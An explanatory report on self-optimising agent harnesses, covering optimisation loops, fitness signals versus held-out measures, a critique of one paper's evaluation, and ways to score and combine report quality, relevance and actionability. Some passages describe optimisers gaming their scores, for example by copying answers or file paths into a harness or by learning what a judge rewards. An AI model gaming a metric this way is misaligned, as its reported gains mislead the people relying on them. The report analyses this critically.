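# Measuring whether self-optimising agent systems improve output quality without human input

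## How does an agent system optimise itself without a person?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An agent system is one or more language models that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web search or a program that runs code. For example, a company might ask a market-research agent where it could sell a new kitchen appliance. The agent searches the web, opens pages, takes notes and writes a report that recommends some markets over others.

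Such an agent combines a model with ordinary software, including the standing instructions, the search tool, the memory, and the check that runs before the report goes out. Engineers call this software the harness. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), it controls what information the model receives at each step, which tools it can call, what is kept when the conversation grows long, and when a task counts as finished. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it the scaffold in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Changing the harness can greatly affect performance even when the model stays the same. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) cite a sixfold gap on a single benchmark from such a change.

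People have mostly revised harnesses by hand, looking through failed runs, editing a prompt and trying again. A self-optimising agent system automates this work. An optimiser, a program that is usually itself a language model, proposes a change to the harness. The changed version is called a candidate. A loop runs the candidate, scores its outputs and keeps it if it scores better than the previous version. This score is called the fitness signal, a term from evolutionary computation, where fitness determines which variants survive. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change.

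Many of these systems are only partly self-optimising. Often a strong model rewrites a weaker model's harness, and the strong model itself usually runs on a fixed harness that people designed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a stricter version in *Self-Harness*, where the same model does the tasks and edits its own harness.

### The loop, step by step

The loop begins by running the current harness on a set of search tasks, whose results the optimiser may use. For the market-research agent, these might be twenty briefs. Each run produces a report and a trace, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Traces get large. In the work of Lee and colleagues, evaluating a single candidate could produce up to ten million tokens (word fragments).

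Then comes scoring. In programming this is fairly easy, because a test suite passes or fails. A market report has no test suite, so the usual substitute is a judge, a language model that scores outputs against a rubric of written criteria. Write $h$ for the harness, $x_i$ for a search task, $\tau_i$ for the trace of the run on that task and $r$ for the scoring function. The fitness signal is typically an average over the $n$ search tasks:

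$$\hat F(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(\tau_i, x_i)$$

What the builder cares about is a different quantity, the expected score over every task the system might meet:

$$F(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,]$$

Lee and colleagues state their objective in this second form, which no loop can compute. A loop can compute only the average score on its own small set of tasks, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from the gap between that average and the objective. Some loops use no absolute score. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, guides the search with a model's preferences between pairs of outputs.

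A score of 0.6 doesn't show what to change, so the optimiser next searches the traces for recurring failures. Zhang and colleagues group failed runs only if they match on three points: why the test rejected the run, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general mechanism lay behind that behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the harness is at fault or the model can't do the task. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, offer a workable test. If the model identifies the right fix in its reasoning but an editing tool rejects the format, the harness is at fault. If every tool call works but every retry still fails on the substance, editing the harness is unlikely to help.

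Traces seem to help optimisers enough to justify their length. Lee and colleagues compared optimisers given different amounts of information on a text-classification problem. The median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy when the optimiser had only scores, 34.9% when it also had a language model's summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it had the raw traces.

Next the optimiser proposes a change, which can be as small as a sentence in a prompt or as large as a rewrite of the whole program. Zhang and colleagues allow only small edits, each tied to a particular failure pattern, and generate several at once. For one model, MiniMax M2.5, their loop kept three edits: create the required output file early, use the correct format for images, and, after fifty tool messages, stop and change approach. Lee and colleagues instead let a coding agent inspect anything from earlier rounds and rewrite any part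 of the program. Since a full evaluation costs money, *StarHarness* (2026) first runs a cheap check that the edit stays within its permitted scope and that the program can get through one task without crashing.

The candidate then runs with the same model, tasks and scorer as the version it would replace. Otherwise, a difference in any of these could change the score.

Systems differ in how they choose which versions to keep. The simplest rule keeps whichever version scores higher. Lee and colleagues keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on accuracy and cost together. Zhang and colleagues split their tasks into two groups, show the optimiser the traces from only one of them, and accept an edit if the number of passed tasks rises in at least one group and falls in neither. Testing on a second group of tasks can change the decision. In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia on software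 bugs, one candidate raised the agent's limit from 12 turns to 18. It did much better on the 12 tasks that had prompted the edit, but the loop rejected it because it did worse on 8 others and exceeded the limit on computing cost.

Most designs stop the loop after a preset number of rounds or when the gains become small. A typical search by Lee and colleagues tried about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

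### What "without human input" can mean

No step in the loop above needs a person to operate it, but this does not rule out human input. "Without human input" can mean that no person writes the criteria, that no person labels the examples, that no person approves the changes, or that no person checks the result. A system can do without people in one of these roles and depend on them completely in another.

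In the system of Zhang and colleagues, the model writes the edits and a fixed rule accepts or rejects them, so their description of it as working without human engineers is accurate for those two steps. But one of their three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, scores a bug fix by running the software project's own tests, which programmers wrote. Every round on that benchmark therefore relies on human judgement, made before the loop started, of what counts as a correct fix. In the text-classification experiments of Lee and colleagues, each description of a legal case similarly comes with the right criminal charge attached, so no person has to label anything while the search runs.

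A system called "self-evolving" may still need a person to approve every change. The definition of harness self-evolution in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) allows for this, and also allows people to supply some of the feedback.

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO appeared to improve itself by modifying its own problem-solving rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the outputs and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, repeat this criticism.

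Loops that use neither written criteria nor labels need some other source of judgement, and the obvious candidate is another model. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) mentions one such system, Retro, which optimises by "self-preference". The builder of the market-research agent has little choice but to use a model as the judge, since nobody has market reports with the correct answers attached.

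### Yuksel and Sawaf's loop

Yuksel and Sawaf (2024), both then at the company aiXplain, presented an early system that tried to do without people in all four roles on this sort of task. In their December 2024 paper, *A Multi-AI Agent System for Autonomous Optimization of Agentic AI Solutions*, they claim that the framework "achieves optimal performance without human input". Yuksel and Sawaf (2025) repeat the phrase "without human input" in a short workshop poster, *Emerging Multi-AI Agent Framework for Autonomous Agentic AI Solution Optimization*. Yuksel, Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) repeat the full claim in a four-author version of the 2024 paper, which appeared under the same title at a workshop in Vienna in July 2025.

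A language model analyses the code of an existing agent system and derives from it the criteria for a good output. A person may revise the criteria, but the method doesn't require it. The system then runs, and a judge, Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, rates the output for clarity, relevance, depth of analysis and actionability (whether a reader could act on the text). The evaluation also includes execution time and success rate. One agent turns the evaluation into hypotheses about what to change, another rewrites the code accordingly, a third runs the new version, and a selection agent compares the result with the best version so far. The printed algorithm reduces the evaluation to one score per output, but it gives no weights for combining measures such as speed and clarity.

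Yuksel and Sawaf report seven case studies. The scores below are those that they state in their text for the refined systems.

| Agent | What the loop added | Scores after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Market research analyst, data analyst, user experience specialist | 0.9 for alignment and relevance, for accuracy and completeness, and for clarity and actionability |
| Medical imaging architect | Regulatory compliance specialist, patient advocate | 0.9 for regulatory compliance, 0.8 for patient-centred design, 0.8 for explainability |
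| Career transition | Domain specialist, skill developer | 91% for alignment with AI expertise, 90% for clarity |
| Supply-chain outreach | Five specialist roles | Improvement in words only |
| LinkedIn posts | Four specialist roles | Improvement in words only |
| Meetings on drug discovery | AI industry experts, regulatory compliance leads | 0.9 or higher in every category |
| Lead generation | Market analyst, business development specialist | 91% for alignment with business goals, 90% for data accuracy |

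Across the cases, the refined systems have median scores near or above 0.9, and their scores vary less than those of the original systems.

The middle column shows that all seven refinements consist largely of adding specialists. Specialist roles may help everywhere. It is also possible that language models tend to suggest more specialists whenever they are asked to improve a team of agents, and that other language models tend to rate the specialists' output highly. The seven cases can't separate these explanations, because the judge's opinion is the only evidence in all of them.

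An appendix describes one round of refinement on a market-research agent. The loop proposed a specialist for finding markets, with web-search tools, an analyst of consumer needs, with a tool for copying text from websites, and a final step to validate and compile the findings. The validation step has no tools, so it can check whether the findings are consistent with each other but cannot look anything up.

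The old version produced a report on two markets, online retail in India and sustainable steel. The new version's report covered seven: health and fitness, sustainable products, smart homes, elderly care, pet care, remote work and educational technology. The evaluation rated the new report better under all five headings, almost always because it covered more markets. The reasons given were that it identified more markets, analysed needs in more of them, was more actionable "due to its broader scope", made recommendations for more markets, and was complete for seven markets rather than two.

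The longer report may have been better, since a company with no idea where to sell might well want seven options. But the comparison didn't cover whether the growth figures were right, whether the sources existed, or whether a client would prefer two markets in depth. A judge that only counted markets would have reached the same verdict. The new report also replaced both of the original markets with seven broad consumer categories.

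### What the scores cannot show

The case studies have a more basic problem than the quality of the judge, because they use the same score to select the winning version and to report its improvement. In the published algorithm, a new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher, and the loop returns the highest-scoring version. The refined system therefore cannot finish with a lower overall score than the original. Reporting that the evolved systems score higher comes close to restating the selection rule. With enough attempts, they would score higher even if the judge assigned scores at random.

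The size of the gain gives some information, since the rule does not guarantee a median near 0.9, but only about how the judge responded to these particular outputs. Yuksel and Sawaf report no results on held-out tasks (tasks not used in the optimisation), so the results don't show whether the refined market-research agent would do better on a new brief. They also report no human ratings, so the results don't show whether a market analyst would agree with the judge.

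The paper acknowledges part of the problem in its limitations section, which says that the method depends on well-defined criteria, that poor criteria can misdirect the refinement, and that the agents cannot discover on their own that a criterion is missing. It also announces a public repository with the original and refined code and the outputs of both, so someone else could in principle have the reports rated.

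There is a smaller oddity in the stopping rule. After scoring a new version, the printed algorithm does two things in this order:

1. If the new score $S_{i+1}$ is greater than the best score $S_{\text{best}}$, set $S_{\text{best}}$ to $S_{i+1}$.
2. If $|S_{i+1} - S_{\text{best}}| < \epsilon$, stop.

The loop stops after any improvement, whatever its size, although the accompanying text says it should stop once improvements become smaller than the threshold $\epsilon$. Suppose the original scores 0.60, the threshold is 0.02, and the first candidate scores 0.75. Step 1 sets the best score to 0.75. Step 2 then compares the candidate's 0.75 with that new best score, finds a difference of zero, and stops, despite the gain of 0.15. The loop continues only after a candidate scores at least $\epsilon$ below the best score, so it returns either the original system or the first version that beat it.

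Comparing the scores before updating the best one would fix this. The error may well be only in the published algorithm, since authors often tidy up algorithms for print and the program behind the case studies may differ. But if the program follows the printed version, each case study shows a single lucky or skilful edit, and the "continuous" refinement that Yuksel and Sawaf describe never took place.

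### From prompts to whole harnesses

Over time, researchers have let optimisers change more of the agent system. The first optimisers worked on prompts. *HarnessX* (2026) names APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder as methods that search for better wording of the instructions without changing tools, memory or control code. In OPRO, as *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) describes it, a language model receives earlier prompts with their scores and writes new ones. GEPA, from 2025, also lets the optimiser reflect on what happened during the runs. Other researchers extended optimisation to the workflow, meaning which agent does what and in which order. *GRAFT* (2026) lists several of these systems: GPTSwarm adjusts both the prompts and the connections between agents, AFlow searches over workflows, and ADAS searches over entire agent programs using an archive of earlier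 designs. Yuksel and Sawaf's work belongs at about this stage. They distinguish it from ADAS by saying that it improves existing systems, whereas ADAS invents new ones. During 2026 the target widened to the whole harness, including the code that manages memory and decides when to stop. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only around the start of that year, when coding agents improved sharply.

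### Fitness signal and final measure

The newer work is also generally more careful to distinguish the fitness signal from the final measure, which the seven case studies do not do. The fitness signal is the score the loop uses to decide which candidate to keep. The final measure is a score kept out of the loop and used only to assess the finished system. Wei and colleagues draw a related distinction, using "self-evolution" only for the process of revising a harness and "self-improvement" only for a gain that a comparison has established, so a system can evolve for many rounds without improving.

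*ActiveSaddler* (2026) uses three sets of tasks that do not overlap. The optimiser learns from the training set, and the development set is used to choose between candidates. The test set is used only once, at the end, and its result is the one to report.

Once a set of tasks has helped to select the harness, it no longer provides an independent check, as Wei and colleagues argue in statistical terms. Zhang and colleagues report gains on tasks that they call held-out. The optimiser never sees the traces from those tasks, but the acceptance rule uses their results and rejects any edit that lowers the number of passes. Part of any gain on those tasks therefore comes from the rule, much as in Yuksel and Sawaf's work. Lee and colleagues kept separate test sets for text classification, but *Vestrum* (2026) points out that on the terminal benchmark they searched on the same 89 tasks on which they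 reported their result. With so few tasks, the easiest way to raise the score is to copy answers, names or file paths into the harness.

The final measure for a system that writes reports needs briefs that the loop never ran and an assessor whose preferences it never had the chance to learn, such as analysts who rate the old and new reports without knowing which is which. New briefs alone are not enough. Suppose the market-research agent has learned to list seven markets because its judge gives long lists high scores. It will list seven markets for a new brief too, and the same judge will again give it a high score, even if the change is of no use to a client. Wei and colleagues sensibly require that no candidate can alter the program that assesses it, but an optimiser can learn what the judge rewards without altering it.

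## How are quality, relevance and actionability turned into scores?

The fitness signal uses a scoring function, $r$, that turns each run of the agent into one number. When the output is a market report, the builder must base $r$ on judgements about prose, usually by scoring several qualities separately and then combining the scores. A mistake in scoring or combining misdirects the optimisation loop, regardless of who chose the criteria.

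Output quality is how well a piece of work meets the standards for its kind. For a market report, these include correct figures, sources that exist, sound reasoning and clear writing. Relevance is how closely the work answers the particular brief. Actionability is whether a reader can tell from it what to do next. An accurate, well-written report on pet care has high quality but no relevance to a company that sells blenders. A report that shows demand for blenders is rising in Vietnam may be high-quality and relevant without showing the company how to start selling there.

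### Output quality: one grade or a list

The quickest way to score quality is to ask a person or a judge for one overall grade. The alternative is a list of yes-or-no requirements. If $c_k$ is 1 when the output meets requirement $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the share of the $m$ requirements that the output meets:

$$q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_k$$

For the market-research agent, the list might have four criteria: every growth figure has a source, every source link opens, the report names a competitor in each market, and the recommendation follows from the evidence. A report that meets three of them scores 0.75.

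Medical researchers have tried both methods on the same texts. Hang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*, put 30 common patient questions to three chatbots. A physician and a nurse then scored the 90 answers with several instruments, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. The median scores were:

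| Instrument | Form | Doubao | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Quality Scale | One grade from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| mDISCERN | Five yes-or-no items, total out of 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| QAMAI | Six items from 0 to 5, total out of 30 | 20 | 25.5 | 22 |
| EQIP | Twenty items (yes, partly, no), as a percentage | 60 | 75 | 73.75 |

The overall grade put Doubao last but gave the other two chatbots the same median. The short yes-or-no list didn't separate those two either. Only the two instruments with finer scales put DeepSeek ahead of ChatGPT, so the fineness of the scale seems to matter more than whether the items are yes-or-no. Coarse scales are a particular problem for self-optimising loops, since two versions of one agent probably differ less than two companies' chatbots. Across all 90 answers, the middle half of the overall grades were all 4. A loop that used this grade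 as its fitness signal would give most of its candidates the same score.

Hang and colleagues found that two raters agreed about as closely on an overall grade as on the yes-or-no items of mDISCERN and EQIP. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.86 for the overall grade, 0.85 for mDISCERN and 0.83 for EQIP, with overlapping margins of error. Both raters had trained on the instruments and practised on ten pilot answers, so less careful raters might well show a difference.

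Another advantage of a list is that a failed item, such as "every source opens", shows the optimiser what to repair. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running loops on contracts, compliance documents and code. In the compliance tests, each case gets three separate results: whether the agent classified the clause correctly, whether it quoted the right passage, and whether its reasoning matched the human reviewer's. An agent can classify a clause correctly but quote the wrong passage, and separate results show the optimiser which of the two to fix.

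Lists also lose information. As Wahi points out, a pass-or-fail record can't show how much too generous a judge was, but a five-point rating can. A requirement missing from the list doesn't affect the score. If all items count equally, inventing a growth figure lowers a report's score by the same amount as leaving out a competitor.

Averages and medians hide serious faults under either method. Reviewers in the study by Hang and colleagues also checked the 90 answers for errors. They found crucial information missing from 8, factual inaccuracies in 6 and fabricated or unsupported content in 5. The median grade for the same answers was 4 out of 5.

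### Relevance

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have long had to put numbers on relevance. A person reads a query and a document and assigns a grade, for example 0 for irrelevant, 1 for marginal, 2 for relevant and 3 for highly relevant. A common way to score a ranked list from such grades is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which gives less credit to items further down:

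$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade of the item in position $i$, and $k$ is the length of the list. Dividing the list's DCG by the DCG of the best possible list gives a normalised score between 0 and 1, called nDCG.

Suppose the market-research agent recommends four markets, and an analyst grades them 3, 0, 2 and 1, in the order in which they appear. There are at least three ways to turn these grades into a score:

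- Three of the four markets have some relevance, which gives 0.75.
- The grades add up to 6 out of a possible 12, which gives 0.50.
- The DCG is 4.43, and the same markets in the best order would have 4.76, so nDCG is 0.93.

The analyst's opinion is the same in all three scores. The first measures how many recommendations are on the subject, the second how relevant they are on average, and the third whether the best ones come first. Readers therefore learn very little from a reported "relevance 0.93" without the formula.

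None of these figures reflects what the report left out. If the analyst knows of a fifth market that deserves a 3, the best possible list of four becomes 3, 3, 2, 1, and nDCG drops to 0.70. If the analyst doesn't know about that market, leaving it out doesn't affect the score. Search-engine researchers partly solve this by pooling and grading the results of many different systems. Someone with a single market-research agent has no such pool, unless they pay for other people's reports on the same brief.

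Graded relevance also scores each item independently, so four recommendations for essentially the same market get full marks if each has a grade of 3.

Evaluators can also give the whole output a single relevance grade. QAMAI does this, with relevance as one of its six items, next to accuracy, clarity, completeness, sources and usefulness. This takes much less work than grading every recommendation, but it doesn't show which parts of a report were off the subject.

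### Actionability

Yuksel and Sawaf had their judge rate actionability directly. Health educators have a proper checklist for it, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes. In AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?*, material counts as actionable when people of different backgrounds and levels of health literacy can work out from it what they can do. The version for printed material has 17 items on understandability and these seven on actionability:

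| Item | Requirement | "Not applicable" allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Clearly identify at least one action for the user | No |
| 21 | Address the user directly when describing actions | No |
| 22 | Break each action into manageable, explicit steps | No |
| 23 | Provide a tangible tool, such as a checklist, wherever one could help | No |
| 24 | Give simple instructions or examples for calculations | Yes, if there are none |
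| 25 | Explain how to use charts, graphs, tables or diagrams to take action | Yes, if there are none |
| 26 | Use visual aids wherever they could make the instructions easier to act on | No |

The rater gives 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree". AHRQ sets a high bar for agreement: the feature must be there nearly all the time, 80% to 100%, and an obvious missed opportunity means "disagree". Items marked "not applicable" drop out of the calculation:

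$$\text{actionability} = 100 \times \frac{\text{items agreed}}{\text{items agreed} + \text{items disagreed}}$$

Suppose a market report recommends a launch in Vietnam, sets out the steps and includes a checklist for choosing a distributor. It meets items 20, 22 and 23. It refers to "companies" and never addresses the client, so it fails item 21. It includes a break-even calculation without explaining it, so it fails item 24. It has no charts, so item 25 does not apply, and the rater thinks it needs none, so it meets item 26. The report therefore meets four of the six applicable items, or 67%.

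Deleting the break-even calculation makes item 24 not applicable and raises the score to four out of five, or 80%. A loop that tried this edit would keep it, even though the client may have needed the calculation.

AHRQ says that PEMAT also doesn't assess accuracy or completeness, so the report would score the same even if Vietnam were a bad choice. AHRQ adds that a high score doesn't guarantee that material will work, and recommends testing it with patients.

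The checklist seems to pick up something that clarity scores miss. In *Large language models and child mortality*, which compares four chatbots, the median answer scored 0.77 out of 1 for understandability and 0 for actionability. Hang and colleagues found a smaller gap, with medians of 80% for understandability and 60% for actionability. But chatbots can score higher on actionability. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both had a median of 80% on questions about lung injuries, according to *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*. These studies used different topics, raters and model versions, so a score of 60% in one may not mean the same as 60% in another. Within a loop, scores are comparable only if the rater and the instructions stay the same.

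Hang and colleagues treat 70% as the acceptable minimum. AHRQ's scoring instructions don't include this threshold, only the guidance that higher scores are better.

Market reports differ more from patient leaflets than chatbot answers to patients do. Even for chatbot answers, *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* treats PEMAT scores as experts' impressions of clarity and practical use, and states that the tool was not designed for chatbots. Some items transfer easily, such as breaking an action into steps, which is as useful to a sales director as to a patient. Addressing the reader directly makes sense in a leaflet but perhaps not in a board paper. A builder who adapts the list should at least check that clients who read the high-scoring reports can say what they would do next.

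### Task success, time and cost

Other measures, once defined, can be calculated without judging the prose. The most common is the success rate, the number of successful runs divided by the number of attempts. For a bug fix, success can mean that the tests pass. For a market report, it might mean only that the agent delivered a document without crashing, so a useless report would count as a success. The rate doesn't measure how good the successful runs were or how close the failed ones came to succeeding.

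The score also depends on the code that does the counting. In one of Wahi's loops, the optimiser changed a prompt so that the agent returned a list of findings instead of a single structured object. The classifications in the list were all correct, but the scoring script was written for the old format and crashed. Depending on how the software handled the crash, the run either halted or received a pass rate of 0%.

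Execution time and cost seem simpler to measure. *AutoDesign* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that improves a harness for turning scientific papers into conference posters. One run of the finished system took under 40 minutes and cost under $3, with 253 tool calls and 11 rounds of editing. The execution time depends partly on how busy the model provider's servers are, and it excludes the time a person spends checking the result. Neither number means much without the success rate, because an agent that gives up immediately uses very little time and money.

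Luo and colleagues also compared cost with quality for different models in the same harness. LongCat-2.0 scored 55.13 out of 100 at $0.27 per poster, Seed 2.1 Pro scored 71.83 at $2.75, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.46 at $10.02. These costs cover the model that designs the poster but not the one that criticises it. LongCat's cost also depended on its provider not charging for text it had already stored.

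The cost per output leaves out the search as well. Luo and colleagues ran theirs for seven days, with 224 subagents and at least 123 iterations. If a search costs $S$, each output costs $c$ to produce, and the company uses the finished system $N$ times, the full cost per output is

$$c + \frac{S}{N}$$

A search that costs $2,000 adds $20 to each report if the company orders 100 reports, and 20 cents if it orders 10,000.

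### Merging the scores

Suppose the agent has produced two reports for the same brief. Report A scores 0.9 for quality, 0.9 for relevance and 0.4 for actionability. Report B scores 0.7 on each. Which report is better depends on the rule:

| Rule | Report A | Report B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.73 | 0.70 | A wins |
| Weighted sum, half the weight on actionability and a quarter on each of the others | 0.65 | 0.70 | B wins |
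| Lowest of the three scores | 0.40 | 0.70 | B wins |
| Plain average, but actionability must reach 0.5 | Rejected | 0.70 | B wins |
| Pareto selection | Kept | Kept | No winner |

**Weighted sums** let a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. Suppose report A scores 0.9 on quality and relevance but 0.4 on actionability, while report B scores 0.7 on all three. If actionability has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest, A's total is $0.9(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.9 - 0.5w$ and B's is always 0.7, so the two are equal at $w = 0.4$. Raising the weight on actionability from 35% to 45% would therefore switch the optimiser from favouring reports like A to favouring reports like B, yet few people could say which of those weights they believe is right.

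PosterBench, the final measure that Luo and colleagues use, shows the same effect with real numbers. Readability has 25% of the weight, layout 20% and information density 15%. Faithfulness to the paper, coverage, visual evidence and aesthetics have 10% each. On 100 papers, AutoDesign beat Claude Design, a commercial system, 78.32 to 70.87, although Claude Design had higher average marks for coverage, visual evidence and aesthetics. Without the penalties for severe faults, AutoDesign's lead, calculated from the published averages, is 5.6 points with these weights but only 1.2 with equal weights.

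The weights may still be sensible, since volunteers who compared the posters without knowing which system had made them also preferred AutoDesign's. But when two posters were within three points of each other on the merged PosterBench score, the volunteers' choice agreed with the score only 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 74.4% when the gap was at least 20 points.

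**Hard thresholds** stop good marks from making up for a serious fault. On the PosterBench weights alone, a poster with zero for faithfulness and full marks elsewhere would score 90. Luo and colleagues therefore cap the total for certain faults, such as severe layout damage. The final score is the weighted sum or the lowest cap that applies, whichever is lower. A poster that fails a standard check on whether it displays properly can't score above 40. In an optimisation loop, however, a threshold gives no credit for progress below it. If actionability must reach 0.5, a candidate that improves from 0.1 to 0.45 still fails, and the optimiser may abandon a promising line of changes.

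**Taking the lowest score** directs all the effort at the weakest measure. This can go too far, since a report with 0.5 on every measure would beat report A despite being far worse in quality and relevance and only slightly better in actionability. Any random error in the lowest score also passes into the result without being averaged out.

**Pareto selection** compares candidates on several measures without weighting them. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the loop keeps every candidate that no other dominates. Lee and colleagues use it for accuracy and the amount of extra text the model must read. In their text-classification results, a harness with no worked examples got 27.4% right with no extra text, one with eight examples got 34.3% with 2,000 tokens, and their evolved harness got 48.6% with 11,400 tokens. None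 of these three dominates another. The evolved harness does dominate one that supplied every available example, which got 40.8% with 12,300 tokens.

The harness with 27.4% accuracy is kept only because no other harness is cheaper. Each new measure gives weak candidates another way to be kept, so a loop with seven measures may discard very little. On the seven PosterBench averages, neither AutoDesign nor Claude Design dominates the other. Someone still has to choose which remaining candidate to use. The stated aim of *AgentFactory* (2026) is a Pareto-optimal system, but its procedure also takes a target for each measure and a function that merges the measures into one number.

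Merging scores by weighted sum can also lose candidates that Pareto selection would keep. Suppose three reports have quality and actionability scores of (0.9, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.9). Pareto selection keeps all three because none dominates another. With weights that sum to 1, the balanced report always scores 0.6, and at least one of the others scores 0.65 or more. A weighted sum therefore never selects the balanced report, even if the client would prefer it. Ranking the reports by the lower of their two scores does select it.

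The separate scores are worth keeping however they are merged. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry*, a company's account of its own product, gives the example of an agent that approves business trips. The agent approves a $4,800 trip without the required sign-off, so the team adds a rule about expensive trips. The agent then starts to escalate emergency trips that it used to handle correctly. Its average score could stay flat if the improvement offset the new errors. Microsoft's tool shows each candidate's scores for policy compliance, cost-awareness and routing accuracy next to those of the old version, and a developer decides whether the improvement justifies the new errors. In a loop without a developer, the outcome depends on how the scores are merged.

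### Exact formulas that measure the wrong thing

A builder who distrusts judges may prefer a formula that always gives the same answer. Wahi used one to check whether an agent had quoted the right passage from a contract. If $A$ is the set of words that the agent quoted and $B$ is the set in the human reviewer's reference passage, the score is the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either:

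$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The agent passes if $J$ is at least 0.50.

Suppose the reference passage has 20 different words, of which nine state the obligation and eleven are boilerplate. An agent that quotes only the nine words stating the obligation matches nine of the 20, so it scores 0.45 and fails, while an agent that quotes only ten of the boilerplate words scores 0.50 and passes.

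Wahi reports that agents reviewing contracts often quoted only the operative sentence or shortened a long provision with an ellipsis, as human reviewers do. The formula gave these answers failing scores, although people who read them judged them correct.

Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. The F1 score, another common measure of overlap, is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two passages. It gives the nine-word answer $18/29$, or 0.62, which passes at the same mark of 0.50. But the ten words of boilerplate score $20/30$, or 0.67, and still beat the correct answer. Both formulas measure how much of the passage the agent copied, regardless of which words carry the obligation.

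An optimiser that read the traces of these failures would probably tell the agent to quote longer passages. The pass rate would go up, but the agent would be no better at finding the clause.

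## Who chooses the criteria when no person does?

Wahi discovered the fault in the overlap formula because people read the answers it had marked as wrong. A loop that runs without people has to get its criteria another way. A model can write them after reading the task or the agent's code. A program can infer them from users' ratings and comments, or from the agent's failures. The loop can also revise its evaluator as it revises the agent. Each method still contains some human judgement, though it's often easy to overlook.

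### How people settle on criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people choose criteria by hand. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria and the developer edits them. Another model then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions to a judge model. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

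In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine industry practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but discovered what those criteria were by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining them and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before people have judged some outputs. The study is small, with nine people working on a single task, but the problem is probably familiar to anyone who has marked essays.

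A client may realise only after reading a report on seven markets that she wanted two markets covered in depth. A loop that fixed its criteria before the first run cannot account for that preference.

### Criteria from the code

In Yuksel and Sawaf's loop, a model derives the criteria from the agent system's code. The criteria still depend on human judgement, because developers wrote the roles, goals and descriptions of the expected output in that code. If the developers forgot to ask for something, the criteria will omit it unless the model adds it from general knowledge.

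The market-research comparison used five headings: potential markets, consumer needs, actionability, product recommendations, and completeness and coherence. None covered accuracy. The edit being tested had given a new specialist the goal of identifying "a wide range of potential markets". Because the edit and the evaluation both favoured range, a different result was very unlikely.

### Criteria from ratings

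*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a task description and fewer than a hundred human ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or down. A language model proposes 17 measures: ten single criteria, five full rubrics and two judge prompts tuned on the rated examples. The program adds candidates from a bank of 48 published metrics, runs the most promising ones on the rated outputs, and uses regression to weight them so that they best reproduce the ratings. It keeps the five measures with the largest weights, then drops any model-written criterion whose scores fall as the ratings rise.

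To check the result, they use Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of pairs of outputs that the measure and the people rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The study also tested criteria that a model wrote from the request alone, and a judge that followed the instructions originally given to the human raters, so it compares three sources of criteria. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the results were:

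| Task | Written by a model from the request | Instructions for human raters | Inferred from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.042 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.260 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.232 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel planning | 0.353 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

The inferred criteria lead in every row, though in some rows the lead is well within the margin of error. The paper's headline gain of 33.4% over an ordinary judge doesn't match these figures, which give 40% for product descriptions. The criteria that a model wrote from the request alone did worse than the raters' instructions on three of the five tasks. Even the best result, a $\tau$ of 0.38, is modest. If there are no ties, it means that the measure matches people's preferences on 69% of pairs, so a loop that relied on it would pick the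 worse output about three times in ten.

Travel planning is the closest of these tasks to market research, and the inferred criteria were least reliable on it. It had only 37 rated examples to learn from, and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, $\tau$ for the inferred criteria fell to −0.034. Ryan and colleagues found on three larger datasets that the correlation stops improving at about 80 ratings, but few companies have that many rated market reports.

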